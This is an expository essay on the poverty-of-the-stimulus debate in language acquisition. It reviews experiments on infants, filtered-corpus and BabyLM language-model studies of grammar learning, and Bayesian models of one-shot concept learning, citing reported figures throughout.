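Linguists have argued over a similar case about the word "one". In "Here's a yellow bottle. Do you see another one?", adults usually take "one" to mean "yellow bottle". The traditional explanation is that "one" replaces a phrase and cannot replace a noun alone. In 2003, Jeffrey Lidz, Sandra Waxman and Jennifer Freedman tested whether 18-month-olds interpret "one" the same way. They showed each infant a yellow bottle, then a yellow bottle and a blue bottle side by side, and asked whether the infant could see another one. The infants looked longer at the yellow bottle. The researchers also searched transcripts of speech to children and found hardly any sentences that would force this interpretation. They concluded that infants know the rule without having learned it.

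Terry Regier and Susanne Gahl replied in 2004 that infants could learn what "one" refers to from the uses they never hear. If "one" could mean any bottle, people would sometimes use it for a bottle of a different colour. Suppose a third of the bottles around a child are yellow, and on ten occasions people say "a yellow bottle" and then "another one". If the second bottle is yellow every time, the evidence favours the narrower meaning, "yellow bottle", by 3^10, or about 59,000 to 1.

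But the size principle can also mislead a learner here. Lisa Pearl and Lidz pointed out in 2009 that people often say things like "Here's a bottle. Do you see another one?", with no adjective. If "one" can replace only a noun, "bottle" is one of a fairly small set of things it could replace. If "one" replaces phrases, the set is larger, because it also includes "yellow bottle", "big bottle" and so on. Each sentence without an adjective therefore favours the noun-only rule, and such sentences are far more common than those with one. Regier and Gahl's learner gets the right answer only if it ignores the sentences without an adjective, and we would need to explain why a child ignores them too.

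Pearl and Benjamin Mis suggested in 2016 that children also use sentences with other pronouns, such as "it", to learn about "one", since those pronouns stand for phrases too. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) adopts their term *indirect positive evidence* for heard sentences from which a learner has to infer something about a different form. Pearl and Mis's simulated learner had not acquired the adult rule, yet it looked at the right bottle as often as the infants did, so the infants may not have acquired the rule either.

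Linguists also dispute the adult rule itself. John Payne, Pullum, Scholz and Eva Berlage argued in 2013, using examples from real texts, that "one" can replace a noun on its own. If they are right, the argument fails at its first step, because children never learn the rule it assumes they know. "One" now looks to be among the weaker examples of the poverty of the stimulus.

### Verbs that don't fit the pattern

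Children also have to learn that some words don't follow a pattern that others do, since they are presumably not born knowing about individual words. People can say "Don't bounce me", but "Don't giggle me" and "an asleep boy" sound wrong even though they are easy to understand (Perek and Goldberg, 2018).

There are two main theories of how children learn such exceptions. According to *entrenchment*, every time a child hears "giggle" in any pattern, the patterns it hasn't appeared in seem less acceptable. According to *pre-emption*, only sentences close in meaning to the unheard one count. A child who hears "The clown made the man laugh" can infer that "The clown laughed the man" is wrong, because the speaker had an occasion to use it and chose a longer sentence instead.

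Pre-emption is closer to what an ideal learner would do. Suppose a child hears 1,000 sentences containing "laugh", 20 of which are about making somebody laugh. If "laughed the man" were acceptable, speakers might use it half the time to express that meaning. Each of the 20 sentences then provides one bit of evidence against it. The other 980 provide almost none, since no one would have used "laughed the man" to say that a man laughed.

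*Learners restrict their linguistic generalizations using preemption but not entrenchment* (2025) compared the theories by teaching adults and children artificial languages. Learners became more cautious when they heard a verb in a competing pattern with a similar meaning, but not when they simply heard the verb many times. Artificial languages let the experimenters control exactly what people hear, which is very hard with real verbs because common verbs tend to occur often in every pattern. But a child hears "laugh" for years, and a short experiment might miss a weak effect of entrenchment.

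### Deleting a construction from a model's training text

Researchers can control everything in a language model's training data, which they cannot do with what a child hears. In 2024 Abhinav Patil and colleagues introduced *filtered corpus training*. They removed the sentences that contained a given construction from Wikipedia text, trained a new model on the rest, and tested whether it could still tell correct uses of the construction from incorrect ones. They did this for fifteen grammatical phenomena in English. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the same fifteen phenomena, reports that these models generally got only slightly worse.

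In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) studied phrases like "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. They trained models on 100 million words, in which they found 2,448 examples of the construction, about 0.02% of all utterances. A model got a test item right if it ranked the correct phrase above four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "a five days". Guessing would succeed 6.25% of the time. Models trained on the full text got about 70% of items right, and models trained without the 2,448 examples still got 47%.

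The search could have missed some examples, so Misra and Mahowald tested whether a few hundred would matter. They added 300 scrambled phrases to the training text, and the models learned almost nothing from them. They also replaced every example of the real construction with phrases like "five beautiful a days". Models trained on this text scored only 37% on the scrambled order, less than other models scored on the real construction without having seen it.

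The models learned some of this from related phrases. They did worse when Misra and Mahowald also took out phrases like "a few days" and sentences like "Six months is a long time", which treat a plural amount as a single thing. Taking out phrases like "the usual forty dollars" made almost no difference. Evening out how often adjectives and numbers follow "a" had one of the largest effects. In ordinary text, adjectives follow "a" about fifteen times as often as numbers do, so part of what the models learned may simply have been that "a beautiful" is a more likely beginning than "a five".

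English speakers can say "I gave the dog a bone" or "I gave a bone to the dog", and they tend to put the shorter phrase first. In *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*, Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) trained models on several versions of an 88-million-word text and measured how strongly each model's choices depended on phrase length.

| What the researchers did to the "give" sentences | Correlation with putting the shorter phrase first |
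|---|---|
| Left them unchanged | 0.43 |
| Included both orders of every sentence | 0.33 |
| Removed them all | 0.24 |
| Removed them and similar patterns with other verbs | 0.22 |
| Switched every sentence to the other order | about 0 |

The preference that remained after removal seems to come from the rest of English, where short phrases also tend to come first. When the researchers rearranged every sentence to put long phrases first, the preference disappeared, and when they also moved the main word of each phrase to the end, it reversed.

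The second and third rows are a little surprising. As Yao and colleagues note, a text with both orders is direct evidence that length doesn't matter, whereas a text with no such sentences is no evidence either way. A Bayesian learner should therefore have a weaker preference after the balanced text, but the models had a stronger one. Perhaps the models had to be trained on the construction before they could apply what they had learned about length to it.

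Dai and colleagues looked for indirect evidence without deciding in advance what it would be. They used *influence functions*, which estimate how a trained model's preferences would shift if a particular training sentence counted for slightly more. For each of the fifteen phenomena, they set aside direct examples and took the 60,000 most influential sentences that remained, about 2.5% of the text. Then they trained new models without those sentences. Accuracy fell 3 to 44 percentage points further than when they removed random sentences of similar length and vocabulary, with a median of about 12.

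The influential sentences often shared part of the structure in question. In one test, a model must link "themselves" to the patients in "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves". One influential sentence for this test was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the same kind of agreement but no clause inside the subject. Removing the evidence for one phenomenon usually had little effect on the others, so these sentences were useful for particular phenomena and not just in general.

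The models tended to lose the most on phenomena they had barely learned in the first place. The filters for direct examples may also have missed some, since Dai and colleagues did not check the remaining sentences by hand. But other work has also found that direct examples often matter less than one might expect. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* found that removing them had a limited effect, which depended on the rule and the type of model. In *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, however, Yao and colleagues found that direct evidence mattered more.

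These experiments are good evidence that a learner can acquire a form it has never encountered, but they do not show that models can tell an accidental gap from a form that speakers avoid. Most of the tests ask a model to choose between two or more phrases. If none of the phrases appears in the training text, their absence gives no reason to prefer one over another, and the model can choose correctly just by picking the one that most resembles the rest of English. Resemblance alone would not rule out "Don't giggle me", which speakers avoid even though it also resembles the rest of English.

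### When a gap is informative

A gap in the data is informative only to a learner that knows roughly how the data were selected. If speakers would use a form once in 10,000 sentences, its absence from a million sentences provides 144 bits of evidence against the form, assuming the sentences are a fair sample. But suppose the learner thinks there is a 1% chance that someone deliberately removed every example. Then, even if the form exists, the chance of not seeing it is at least 1%. The Bayes factor against the form therefore cannot exceed 100, or less than seven bits, however long the text is.

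Children have a mild version of this problem. Adults avoid long, complicated sentences when they talk to small children, so a child who never hears a certain kind of question can't be sure whether it is ungrammatical or just too hard for a two-year-old. Pre-emption helps because the child can compare what people say with other ways of saying the same thing.

The problem is more serious for a learner trained on a text from which an editor has deleted a whole subject. If the learner treats the text as a fair sample, it will become very confident that the missing things don't exist. If it suspects a deletion, its beliefs about them will stay close to its prior, except for what it can infer from related material. If it knows what kind of thing the editor removed, the gap may even help it. A reader whose book skips from chapter 6 to chapter 8 knows there was a chapter 7 and can guess what happened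 in it from the chapters around it.

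## What neural networks trained on child-sized input have shown

Researchers train a neural network on about as much language as a child hears and then check whether it has learned the rule. This tests learnability more directly than counting decisive questions in transcripts, as Pullum and Scholz and then Legate and Yang did, because counting cannot show whether a learner would use those questions. If a network without built-in grammar succeeds, children may not need built-in grammar either.

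In *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir describe an ideal version of this test. The learner would be able to represent the rule but have no bias towards it, the training text would match what children hear, and researchers would be able to inspect what the learner ends up knowing. Current networks fall short on all three. Nobody knows exactly what biases they have, most of them get text without tone of voice or anything to look at, and no one can read a grammar off the millions of numbers inside them. Lan and colleagues use them anyway, as stand-ins for better learners that someone might build later. For this purpose a network only has to be good at finding whatever patterns the text contains, even if it doesn't learn the way a child does.

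### Scoring a network on pairs of sentences

Most of these tests use *minimal pairs*, two nearly identical sentences of which only one is grammatical. A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole sentence. Researchers often convert the result to *perplexity*, which is one divided by the geometric mean of the word probabilities. If a model gives an eight-word sentence a probability of 1 in 2^40, the perplexity is 2^5, or 32, the same as if each word had been one of 32 equally likely options. The model gets a pair right if the grammatical sentence has the lower perplexity. The score is the share of pairs it gets right, so guessing scores 50%.

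This method measures how probable a sentence is, not whether it is grammatical. Lan and colleagues point out that "is" is likely after "The keys to the cabinet", although it is ungrammatical. "Splat" is an unlikely end to "John would like to eat a freshly made", although it is grammatical. Comparing two sentences with nearly the same words and meaning removes much of this problem, but a model can still choose correctly for the wrong reason. In 2005 Florencia Reali and Morten Christiansen found that very simple statistics about which words follow which were often enough to pick out the right yes/no question. For example, "who is" is much more common in English than "who hungry". Three years later Xuân-Nga Cao Kam and colleagues showed that this success did not carry over to other types of question.

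### Four classic cases on one test

Xiulin Yang, Arianna Bisazza, Nathan Schneider and Ethan Wilcox built a test called PoSH-Bench, described in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*. It covers yes/no questions, islands, "wanna" and binding. The binding pairs test words like "himself", which normally have to refer to someone in their own clause. "The boy said the girl likes herself" is fine, but "The boy said the girl likes himself" is not, because the boy is in a different clause. The four cases divide into nine types of sentence pair, with 500 pairs of each.

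The researchers built three training texts of 10, 30 and 50 million words, to span the estimates of what a child hears by age five, and a fourth of 100 million. About three quarters of the words in the three smaller texts come from conversations, film subtitles and other speech, and the rest from simple writing. They made two versions of each smaller text. One left out the decisive sentences, which they call *direct positive evidence*, and the other kept them at their natural rate, about 0.22% of all sentences for yes/no questions and 0.07% for binding. They did not identify any such evidence to remove for islands or "wanna".

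They then trained *transformers*, the type of network behind today's chatbots, on each text. For comparison, they trained *LSTMs*, an older type of network, and *5-gram models*, which predict each word from the four before it.

| Model and training text | Islands | Yes/no questions | Binding | "Wanna" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 10 million words, direct evidence removed | 68% | 56% | 53% | 78% |
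| Transformer, 10 million words, direct evidence kept | 68% | 55% | 53% | 65% |
| Transformer, 50 million words, direct evidence removed | 72% | 54% | 65% | 85% |
| Transformer, 50 million words, direct evidence kept | 76% | 54% | 62% | 75% |
| Transformer, 100 million words, direct evidence kept | 82% | 52% | 73% | 92% |
| 5-gram model, 10 million words, direct evidence removed | 58% | 61% | 45% | 77% |

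Trained on only 10 million words with no direct evidence, the transformers did better than chance in all four cases. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence against the claim that innate syntax is the only way to reach the right generalizations. But some of the margins are small. A model that chose correctly on one pair in nine and at random on the rest would score 56%. The score for yes/no questions did not improve with ten times as much text: at 100 million words it was 52%, no better than chance, and the LSTMs fell to 45%.

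The 5-gram model cannot group words into phrases, yet when trained on 10 million words it beat the transformer on yes/no questions and matched it on "wanna". Scores at this level are therefore poor evidence that a model has learned a structure-dependent rule. The "wanna" test compares sentences such as "When do you wanna laugh?" and "Who do you wanna laugh?", and a model could choose correctly just by learning which question words tend to occur with "laugh".

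Accuracy also varied widely between types of sentence pair. Transformers trained on 100 million words got 91% of the binding pairs right when they only had to link "herself" to the girl in the nearer clause. They got 55% right on pairs like "The boy said the girl's dad likes himself", where "himself" has to refer to "dad", not "girl". To get these right, a model has to treat "the girl" as part of the larger phrase "the girl's dad". These models seem to have learned to link the pronoun to something nearby without working out the structure of the phrase.

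Yang and colleagues compare these scores with those of children in earlier studies. On binding, children aged about four to four and a half scored 57.5%, and children just over six scored 89%. In Crain and Nakayama's experiment, the younger children asked 38% of the questions correctly and the older ones 80%. The scores are not directly comparable, because a child who has to produce a question can make many kinds of mistake, while a model only chooses between two sentences. The types of mistake are more informative, because the children in Crain and Nakayama's experiment never followed the first-auxiliary rule, but a transformer trained on 100 million words gives a question formed by that rule the better score almost half the time.

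An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. In 2023 Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on 9.6 million words from CHILDES, a large collection of conversations with children, and tested how they turned statements into yes/no questions. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026), the networks did not follow the main-clause rule. Yedetore and Najoung Kim got better results in 2024 when they also trained transformers on what the sentences meant. This fits Berwick and Chomsky's complaint that strings of words are only part of what needs explaining. However, most of the positive results on yes/no questions come from artificial data.

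These failures may be due more to the models than to the rarity of the decisive questions. At the natural rate, the 50-million-word text contained up to about 14,500 of them, nearly twice as many as Pullum and Scholz's estimate for a three-year-old, though the true number is probably lower because the researchers' filter was deliberately broad. The transformers scored 54% whether or not the text included these questions.

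Yang and colleagues also tried adding biases that might help models learn from the 10-million-word text. They trained some models on strings of matched brackets before any English, a method called *Dyck pretraining*. In others, they steered attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word influences the processing of another, towards words close together in the sentence's grammatical tree. In a third group, they penalized attention to distant words, strongly at first to imitate a small child's limited memory, and cut the penalty by 40% with each pass through the text.

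The tree-guided models did best on broad tests of English grammar, but the differences were smaller on PoSH-Bench. Tree guidance helped with yes/no questions and binding but not islands, while bracket practice combined with the fading penalty helped with islands. No single bias helped in every case. Yang and colleagues tried only one version of each bias, with fixed settings, so a better version might still work. The tree-guided models also depended on a program that could already analyse English sentences, so they are a poor model of a child starting from nothing.

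### Islands and their exceptions

The strongest claim of success concerns questions with "who" and "what". In "I know who you talked with yesterday", "who" stands for the missing person after "with". Linguists call "who" the *filler* and the missing place the *gap*. English normally requires both or neither, so it rules out "I know who you talked with Mary yesterday", which has a filler without a gap, and "I know that you talked with yesterday", which has a gap without a filler.

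In 2024 Ethan Wilcox, Richard Futrell and Roger Levy published tests of several networks on sentences with fillers and gaps. After a filler, the networks assigned a higher probability to a gap later in the sentence, but this effect was weaker where the gap would fall inside an island. One of the networks was trained on 90 million words of Wikipedia, roughly as many words as a child hears in eight years. Wilcox and colleagues concluded that a learner can pick up the rules for gaps from its input without being biased towards them.

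Lan and colleagues replied that the networks had handled only the easier cases. A gap inside an island can become acceptable when the sentence has another gap outside it, and the gap that depends on the other is called a *parasitic gap*. For example, "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon" is grammatical, and means that somebody will be annoyed by John's talking to them. Filling the second gap, as in "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon", makes the sentence ungrammatical. Sentences with "and" have a similar pattern, called *across-the-board movement*. "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon" is grammatical, but adding "you" after "annoy" makes it ungrammatical.

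They tested seven models on thousands of sentences of each kind, and counted a model as right if it gave even a slightly higher probability to "soon" than to "you". GPT-3, trained on text equal to about 10,300 years of a child's input, got 41% right for parasitic gaps and 72% for across-the-board movement. None of the other models scored above 18% on parasitic gaps or 30% on across-the-board movement, and in most cases they gave the ungrammatical sentence the higher probability.

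A model might have learned the rule and still get this wrong because "you" is such a common word. Lan and colleagues therefore ran a more forgiving test. They compared each sentence with one that had no filler, such as "I know that John's talking to Mary is going to annoy you soon", and checked only whether the filler raised the model's probability of a gap relative to no gap. Only GPT-3 and a similar model, GPT-J, performed convincingly. GPT-2 scored under 80%, even though it was trained on the equivalent of about 730 years of input.

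They also tested whether the problem was the text or the network by adding 200 sentences with these constructions to the Wikipedia text and training a transformer on it again.

| Test | Score with the original text | Score with 200 added sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Parasitic gaps, direct comparison | 1% | 5% |
| Parasitic gaps, forgiving test | 14% | 66% |
| Across-the-board movement, direct comparison | 14% | 36% |
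| Across-the-board movement, forgiving test | 57% | 97% |

The network learned much more about these sentences when it saw more of them, so Lan and colleagues think the original text was probably too poor to learn them from. This would support Chomsky's argument, though they call the evidence tentative. They trained the network only once on the new text, and they made the added sentences from patterns like those in the test. A training sentence might be "I know who John saw yesterday and kissed today". It is simpler than the test sentences but begins the same way, so the improvement could partly come from practice with that type of sentence. Even after training on the new text, the network gave the wrong word a higher probability in about 95% of the parasitic-gap sentences.

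It also matters at what age people learn these exceptions, which the paper doesn't say. At the 11 million words a year that Lan and colleagues assume, a fifteen-year-old has heard about 165 million words. If people learn parasitic gaps that late, the Wikipedia models had less input than the people they are compared with. Too little input can't explain GPT-2's poor results, since it had about fifty times as much as a fifteen-year-old.

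Whether models appear to learn islands at all depends on the test. Chi-Yun Chang and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained on 10 to 100 million words failed to learn two kinds of island on which Yang and colleagues' transformers did well. Chang's tests were stricter. In one PoSH-Bench test, a model has to choose "What did the girl see that he likes?" over "What did the girl see whether he likes?", which it could do simply because "see that" is more common than "see whether".

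### The BabyLM Challenge

Since 2023, researchers in the BabyLM Challenge have competed to train the best language models they can on limited text. The Strict track allows at most 100 million words, and Strict-Small allows 10 million. Entrants can choose their own text within these limits. For the first two years they could train on it any number of times, but since 2025 they have been limited to ten passes. In 2026 the organizers also allowed images paired with the text and feedback from a larger model in these tracks, according to the competition's website (BabyLM Challenge, 2026).

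A model that makes ten passes over 100 million words processes a billion words, while a child hears most sentences once. The organizers of the early rounds defended repetition by arguing that people can go back over what they remember. Bazin and colleagues reply that nobody has justified treating a child's memory as another pass through the data.

One of the main tests is BLiMP, a set of 67,000 minimal pairs covering twelve areas of English grammar. Individual people get close to 90% of the pairs right, and their combined judgements are right for 96%.

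| Year | Model | Words in the training text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | ELC-BERT, a winning entry | 10 million | 80% |
| 2024 | GPT-BERT, the winning entry | 10 million | 81% |
| 2024 | GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% |
| 2026 | Best English score in the Strict track by 6 May | 100 million | 81% |

The 2026 score comes from *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), which compares it with a French model. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) describes the 2025 Strict-Small winner, which learned by guessing hidden words, with the choice of hidden words changing during training. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that some Strict entries that year beat the best earlier methods. GPT-BERT nevertheless has the highest BLiMP score of any model Bazin and colleagues reviewed. Both results can be true because the competition includes many tests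 besides BLiMP.

The final results of the 2026 BabyLM challenge are not out yet. The organizers plan to hold their workshop in late October, according to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026). So far, the scores with 10 million words look lower than in earlier years. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reports that the organizers' two reference models scored 65% and 72% on BLiMP in July. A model in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) ranked eighth of 127 on BLiMP with 72%. The limit on passes through the training data may explain part of the drop.

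GPT-BERT's 86% score after training on 100 million words is impressive, but its training text was very different from a child's input. Only about a tenth was speech to children. A third came from educational web pages and another third from Cosmopedia, a collection of machine-written textbooks and stories. The model that wrote Cosmopedia was trained on far more text than any child hears, and its sentences may have passed some of what it learned on to GPT-BERT. PoSH-Bench has a milder version of this problem, since 22 million words of its largest training text are machine-written children's stories.

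The best BabyLM models tend to learn by filling in hidden words using the words on both sides, whereas someone listening to speech has only the words spoken so far. GPT-2, which predicts each word from the earlier ones, scored 75% on BLiMP after training on 100 million words of BabyLM text.

These models learn much of their grammar from the first 10 million words. When Bazin and colleagues compared results across studies, they found that extra text mostly helped where models were already doing fairly well. Whether the text resembled a child's input made little difference. In one study, GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words from CHILDES or from Wikipedia got the same BLiMP score, although Yang and colleagues found that child-like text worked better than Wikipedia for some of their cases. Bazin and colleagues suggest that networks and children must learn in different ways. This is plausible,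 but equal scores alone don't establish it, because Wikipedia and family conversations share most of the grammar that BLiMP tests.

Another test in the 2023 competition measured the networks' biases more directly. The researchers gave a model examples that fitted both a rule about grammar, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and a rule about the surface of the sentence, such as whether "the" comes before "a". They then checked which rule it applied to new sentences. The best Strict entry slightly favoured the grammatical rule, but most entries followed the surface rule. So these networks do have a prior, but it often fits human grammar badly.

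### Whether language models refute Chomsky

According to Bazin and colleagues, researchers who think language models have refuted the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument include Richard Futrell, Kyle Mahowald and Steven Piantadosi, who wrote *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023). On the other side, Lan and colleagues cite 2023 replies to Piantadosi by Roni Katzir, who is one of their group, and by Jordan Kodner, Sarah Payne and Jeffrey Heinz, in support of the view that these models are not plausible accounts of how people know language.

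Both sides could be partly right, because a network that works nothing like a human mind could still show that the input contains enough information to learn a rule.

If a network learned the main-clause rule from 30 million words of ordinary speech, and passed tests that a 5-gram model could not, this would refute the claim that nobody could learn the rule from such input without innate grammar. Children might still have innate grammar and use it, even if the rule can be learned without it. The network's design might also have helped. Engineers have spent decades choosing designs that work well on language, as Lan and colleagues point out, so any relevant biases are more likely to help than to hurt.

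No network trained on child-sized input has clearly passed such a test yet. Large models do much better. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 which sentence in each PoSH-Bench pair was grammatical, it scored over 90% on all nine types of pair. But large models learn from vastly more text than a child hears, presumably including what linguists have written about sentences like these. Their scores show that a network can learn these distinctions from some body of text, but leave open whether a child's input is enough. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the BabyLM results neither refute nor prove the argument.

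Failure is even harder to interpret than success. A network might fail because the text lacks the evidence, because the network cannot use the evidence, or because it needs something that text leaves out, such as what the speaker meant. The transformers that scored 54% had seen thousands of decisive questions, so we can learn little about the input from their failure. Lan and colleagues' experiment is better evidence, because their network improved when it was retrained on richer text. But a different network might learn the same thing from the original text.

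Even if the failure of every such network showed that learners need some bias, it would take a separate argument to show that the bias is specific to grammar. Lan and colleagues explicitly leave open whether the knowledge they study is specific to language or shared with other kinds of thinking.

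## Structured priors and learning a concept from one example

The networks in the BabyLM Challenge have biases that nobody chose and that are hard to identify from the outside. Some psychologists instead write down an explicit prior, give it to a simulated learner, and check whether that learner generalizes from a few examples the way people do.

Learners that can pick up a concept from one example usually have *structured* priors, meaning that they build hypotheses from reusable parts, or that they have priors at several levels, so that what they learn about one concept changes what they expect of the next. Parts are useful because a short list of them can describe many concepts. With ten basic strokes and four ways of joining each stroke to the next, a learner can describe 16,000 three-stroke characters (10 × 10 × 10 × 4 × 4).

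### One dalmatian or three

Suppose a child sees a dalmatian run past and hears someone say "dog". The word could mean dogs, dalmatians, animals, spotted things, running things or the front half of a dog. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, proposed that learners consider only categories that fit together in a tree, with dalmatians inside dogs and dogs inside animals. Every other set of objects gets a prior of zero. This restriction is drastic, but a learner who gave equal weight to every possible set would have no reason to apply the word to anything new.

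Several meanings in the tree still fit Max. To choose between them, the learner combines its prior with the size principle, which favours smaller categories more strongly with each example. Suppose the learner thinks a new word is nine times as likely to mean "dog" as "dalmatian", and there are five times as many dogs as dalmatians. After one dalmatian, the size principle favours "dalmatian" 5 to 1, so "dog" stays ahead by 9 to 5. After three, it favours "dalmatian" 125 to 1, which puts "dalmatian" ahead by about 14 to 1.

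Xu and Tenenbaum tested this on 22 adults and on children aged three and four. A puppet called Mr. Frog, who spoke a different language, wanted help finding all the "feps". Participants saw either one fep or three, then decided which other objects were feps. The adults worked with photographs and the children with toys. The table gives the results for the adults and for the second of two experiments with children, in which terriers replaced the dalmatians. The figures are averages over animals, vegetables and vehicles, and dogs stand for the middle level of each tree.

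| Examples of the new word | Adults: other dogs | Adults: other animals | Children: other dogs | Children: other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dalmatian | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| Three dalmatians | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Three different dogs | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| Three different animals | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

Children apparently narrow a word's meaning based on how many examples of it they see, not how many times they hear it. In the experiment, some children saw one toy and others saw three similar toys. The experimenter named the single toy three times so that every child heard the word equally often, but only the children who saw three toys narrowed the meaning. This counts against the simpler theory that children just strengthen the link between a word and whatever they see when they hear it.

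After one example, adults were much more willing than children to extend the word to other dogs. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that adults prefer middle-sized categories, such as dogs, because of their long experience with words. If so, adults learned part of their prior.

### How a few bags of marbles teach a prior

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described a simple case of learning a prior in 1955, and Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007) modeled it mathematically in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*. Someone has a stack of bags of marbles and draws five from each of three bags. The first five are all black, the next five all white, and the last five all black.

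One theory about the stack is that each bag holds a single colour, black or white. Another is that every bag holds an even mixture. Five marbles from one bag are certain to match under the first theory, but match only one time in 16 under the second. Five matching marbles from a bag are therefore four bits of evidence for the single-colour theory, and three such bags give twelve bits, or odds of about 4,000 to 1. A single black marble from a fourth bag is then enough to conclude that the rest of that bag is black, just as one die was enough for the fifty-first drawer in the earlier example.

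"Each bag holds a single colour" is an *overhypothesis*. It limits the possibilities a learner has to consider for a new bag, without specifying which colour any particular bag holds.

Kemp and colleagues' model also handles bags that are partly mixed. It has three levels:

- The lowest level is the share of each colour in each bag.
- The middle level has two numbers: β, the average share of a colour across the whole stack, and α, which is small if each bag tends towards one colour and large if every bag resembles the average.
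- The top level is the learner's initial expectation about α, which the researchers fix in advance.

If the learner knew α and β, and k of the first n marbles from a new bag were black, the probability that the next one is black would be

(k + αβ) / (n + α)

So the learner acts as if it had added α imaginary marbles, in average proportions, to the real ones. Suppose half the marbles in the stack are black and the learner draws one black marble from a new bag. If α is 0.1, the next marble has a 95% chance of being black. If α is 10, the chance is only 55%. In practice the learner has to estimate α and β from earlier bags while learning what is in them.

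People reason about groups of people in a similar way. In 1983 Richard Nisbett and colleagues asked participants to imagine visiting an island and meeting one member of a tribe called the Barratos, who was brown-skinned and obese. Participants concluded that most Barratos were brown, but estimated that far fewer were obese. They explained that members of a tribe share a skin colour but differ in weight. Kemp and colleagues gave their model data on 20 invented tribes with this pattern, and its predictions for a new tribe differed between the two traits in the same way. For skin colour, one member of the new tribe was almost as informative as twenty. When α and β were fixed in advance, the data on the other twenty tribes had no effect on the model's predictions about the new one.

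Children have an overhypothesis of this kind about the names of objects, called the *shape bias*. They expect things with the same name to have the same shape, even if they differ in colour or material. In 1988 Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones found that two-year-olds preferred to extend a new name to objects of the same shape rather than the same texture, size or colour. With this bias, a child who has seen one cup can recognize most others.

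Smith and colleagues showed in 2002 that laboratory training could give children the shape bias before it normally emerges. Experience can therefore produce the bias, even though its strength and early appearance might suggest that it is innate. Kemp and colleagues call the result strong evidence that children learn the bias, but untrained children might still acquire it in some other way. The study does show that children can acquire from examples a prior strong enough to let them learn from one example.

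The marbles show that a general expectation need not be innate, even if a child has it before knowing many particulars. If someone draws two marbles from each of ten bags, and every pair matches, the single-colour theory gains ten bits of evidence. The learner is then nearly sure about bags in general after seeing only two marbles from each.

### Learning a character by working out how to draw it

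Neural networks were already very good at recognizing handwritten digits when researchers began to test them on single examples, but they needed a large amount of training data. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) cites an error rate of 0.2% after such training, close to human performance. In *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015), Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum wanted to test learners on one example. They collected Omniglot, a set of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, along with recordings of people drawing them.

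They also built a learner, *Bayesian Program Learning* or BPL, which treats each character as a short program for drawing it. The model invents and draws a character in five steps:

1. It chooses how many strokes the character has. A stroke starts when the pen touches the paper and ends when it lifts.
2. It builds each stroke from a library of simple movements, where each movement affects which one is likely to come next.
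3. It decides how the strokes relate to each other. A new stroke can start at the beginning of an earlier one, at its end, somewhere along it, or independently.
4. To draw one copy, it adds motor noise, which slightly changes the shape, size and position of the strokes. It may also stretch or tilt the whole character.
5. It turns the path of the pen into ink on a grid of black and white pixels.

The first three steps define the character, and the last two account for the differences between copies of it. The model learned the library of movements and the probability of each choice from 30 alphabets, using both pictures of the characters and recordings of how they were drawn. It can therefore make a good estimate of how much copies of a character usually differ, even if it has seen only one copy.

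To learn a new character from a single picture, the model searches for the programs most likely to have produced that picture. It starts with quick guesses about the strokes, then refines the best ones. To judge whether a second picture shows the same character, it adjusts those programs to fit the second picture and calculates how probable they make that picture.

In the main test, people and models saw one new character and had to find another copy of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. Guessing gives an error rate of 95%. Lake and colleagues also retrained some models on only five alphabets, using two different sets of five, because few people know 30 alphabets.

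| Learner | Errors after 30 alphabets | Errors after 5 alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5% | – |
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.3% and 4.0% |
| BPL without learned knowledge of how copies vary | 11.0% | – |
| BPL limited to one stroke per character | 14.0% | – |
| Siamese network, designed for this kind of test | 8.0% | – |
| Ordinary image-recognition network | 13.5% | 24.0% and 22.3% |
| Hierarchical deep model | 34.8% | – |

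BPL's lead over people may not mean much, because the participants answered quickly and had no reward for accuracy. The last column shows that with a sixth of the alphabets, BPL did almost as well as before, while the ordinary network made nearly twice as many errors as it had before. The built-in structure seems to supply much of what the network had to learn from the other 25 alphabets.

BPL can also draw characters. Judges who saw nine copies of a new character drawn by people and nine drawn by the model identified the model's set 52% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. When people and the model invented new characters to fit a foreign alphabet, judges were right 49% of the time. Lake and colleagues acknowledge that the model still doesn't capture some features people notice, such as parallel lines and symmetry.

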